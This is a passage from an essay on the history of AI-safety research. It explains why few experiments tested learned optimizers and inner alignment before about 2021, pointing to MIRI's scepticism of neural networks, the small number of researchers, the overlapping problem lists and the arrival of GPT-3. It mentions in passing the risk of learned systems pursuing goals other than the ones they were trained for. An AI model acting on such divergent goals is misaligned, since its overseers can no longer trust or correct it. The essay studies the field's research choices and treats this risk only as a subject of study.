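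At MIRI, concern about inner alignment could also lead researchers away from neural networks. Hubinger, who stressed that he was not speaking for MIRI, told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he and many of his colleagues there considered inner alignment the main obstacle to making scaled-up machine learning safe. He was relatively optimistic and wanted to find a solution within machine learning. Many of the others thought this approach was very unlikely to produce aligned systems, so they looked for a different understanding of intelligence that might be easier to make safe. If he described their view correctly, some of the people most worried about learned optimizers had a principled reason not to experiment on them, because they did not expect to build on neural networks at all.

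But this explanation applies to only a handful of people, and not to Leike and colleagues, who thought they could learn something about very powerful agents from tiny gridworlds. They argued that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple environment is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Hubinger himself did not rule out early experiments, since he published his list of proposals about three months after the paper.

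### Few people and many problems

The field was also very small. *Concrete Problems*, MIRI's machine learning agenda, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the learned optimization paper have 23 authors between them. This isn't a count of the whole field, but the same people were repeatedly involved with these papers. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, suggested ideas that inspired parts of MIRI's agenda, commented on *AI Safety Gridworlds* and later worked with the learned optimization paper's lead author.

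The first three papers listed 21 problems in total, with considerable overlap. Leike and colleagues wrote that the field had no general consensus on what its problems were, and they left out several they considered important, because these were hard to express as gridworlds. The field had too few researchers to run most of the possible experiments on so many problems. None of the three lists yet included learned optimizers, so it is unsurprising that researchers didn't test for them.

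The shortage of researchers makes the other explanations more plausible, though it can't explain why researchers chose one problem over another. Somebody in a large field usually tries the idea that most specialists consider premature or badly defined. This field was so small that a subject could go without experiments because a few people judged that human feedback was more urgent, or that learned optimizers were a problem for the future.

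The dates also make the neglect look less severe. Few people had a clear description of what to test for before June 2019. Mikulik and colleagues published their comparison of trained networks with Bayesian agents in 2020, and the group's experiments on small agents with misleading cues followed in 2021. A delay of one or two years is ordinary for a new concept in a small field.

Timing may be another reason those studies did not start a larger programme on recurrent meta-RL. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, about a year after the learned optimization paper named the problem. It also adapted to new tasks with fixed weights, and it was much closer to the systems that safety researchers worried about. Researchers who might have spent the next few years on bandit networks, until then the best available example of the problem, now had a more relevant subject. This explanation is a guess based on the order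 of events.
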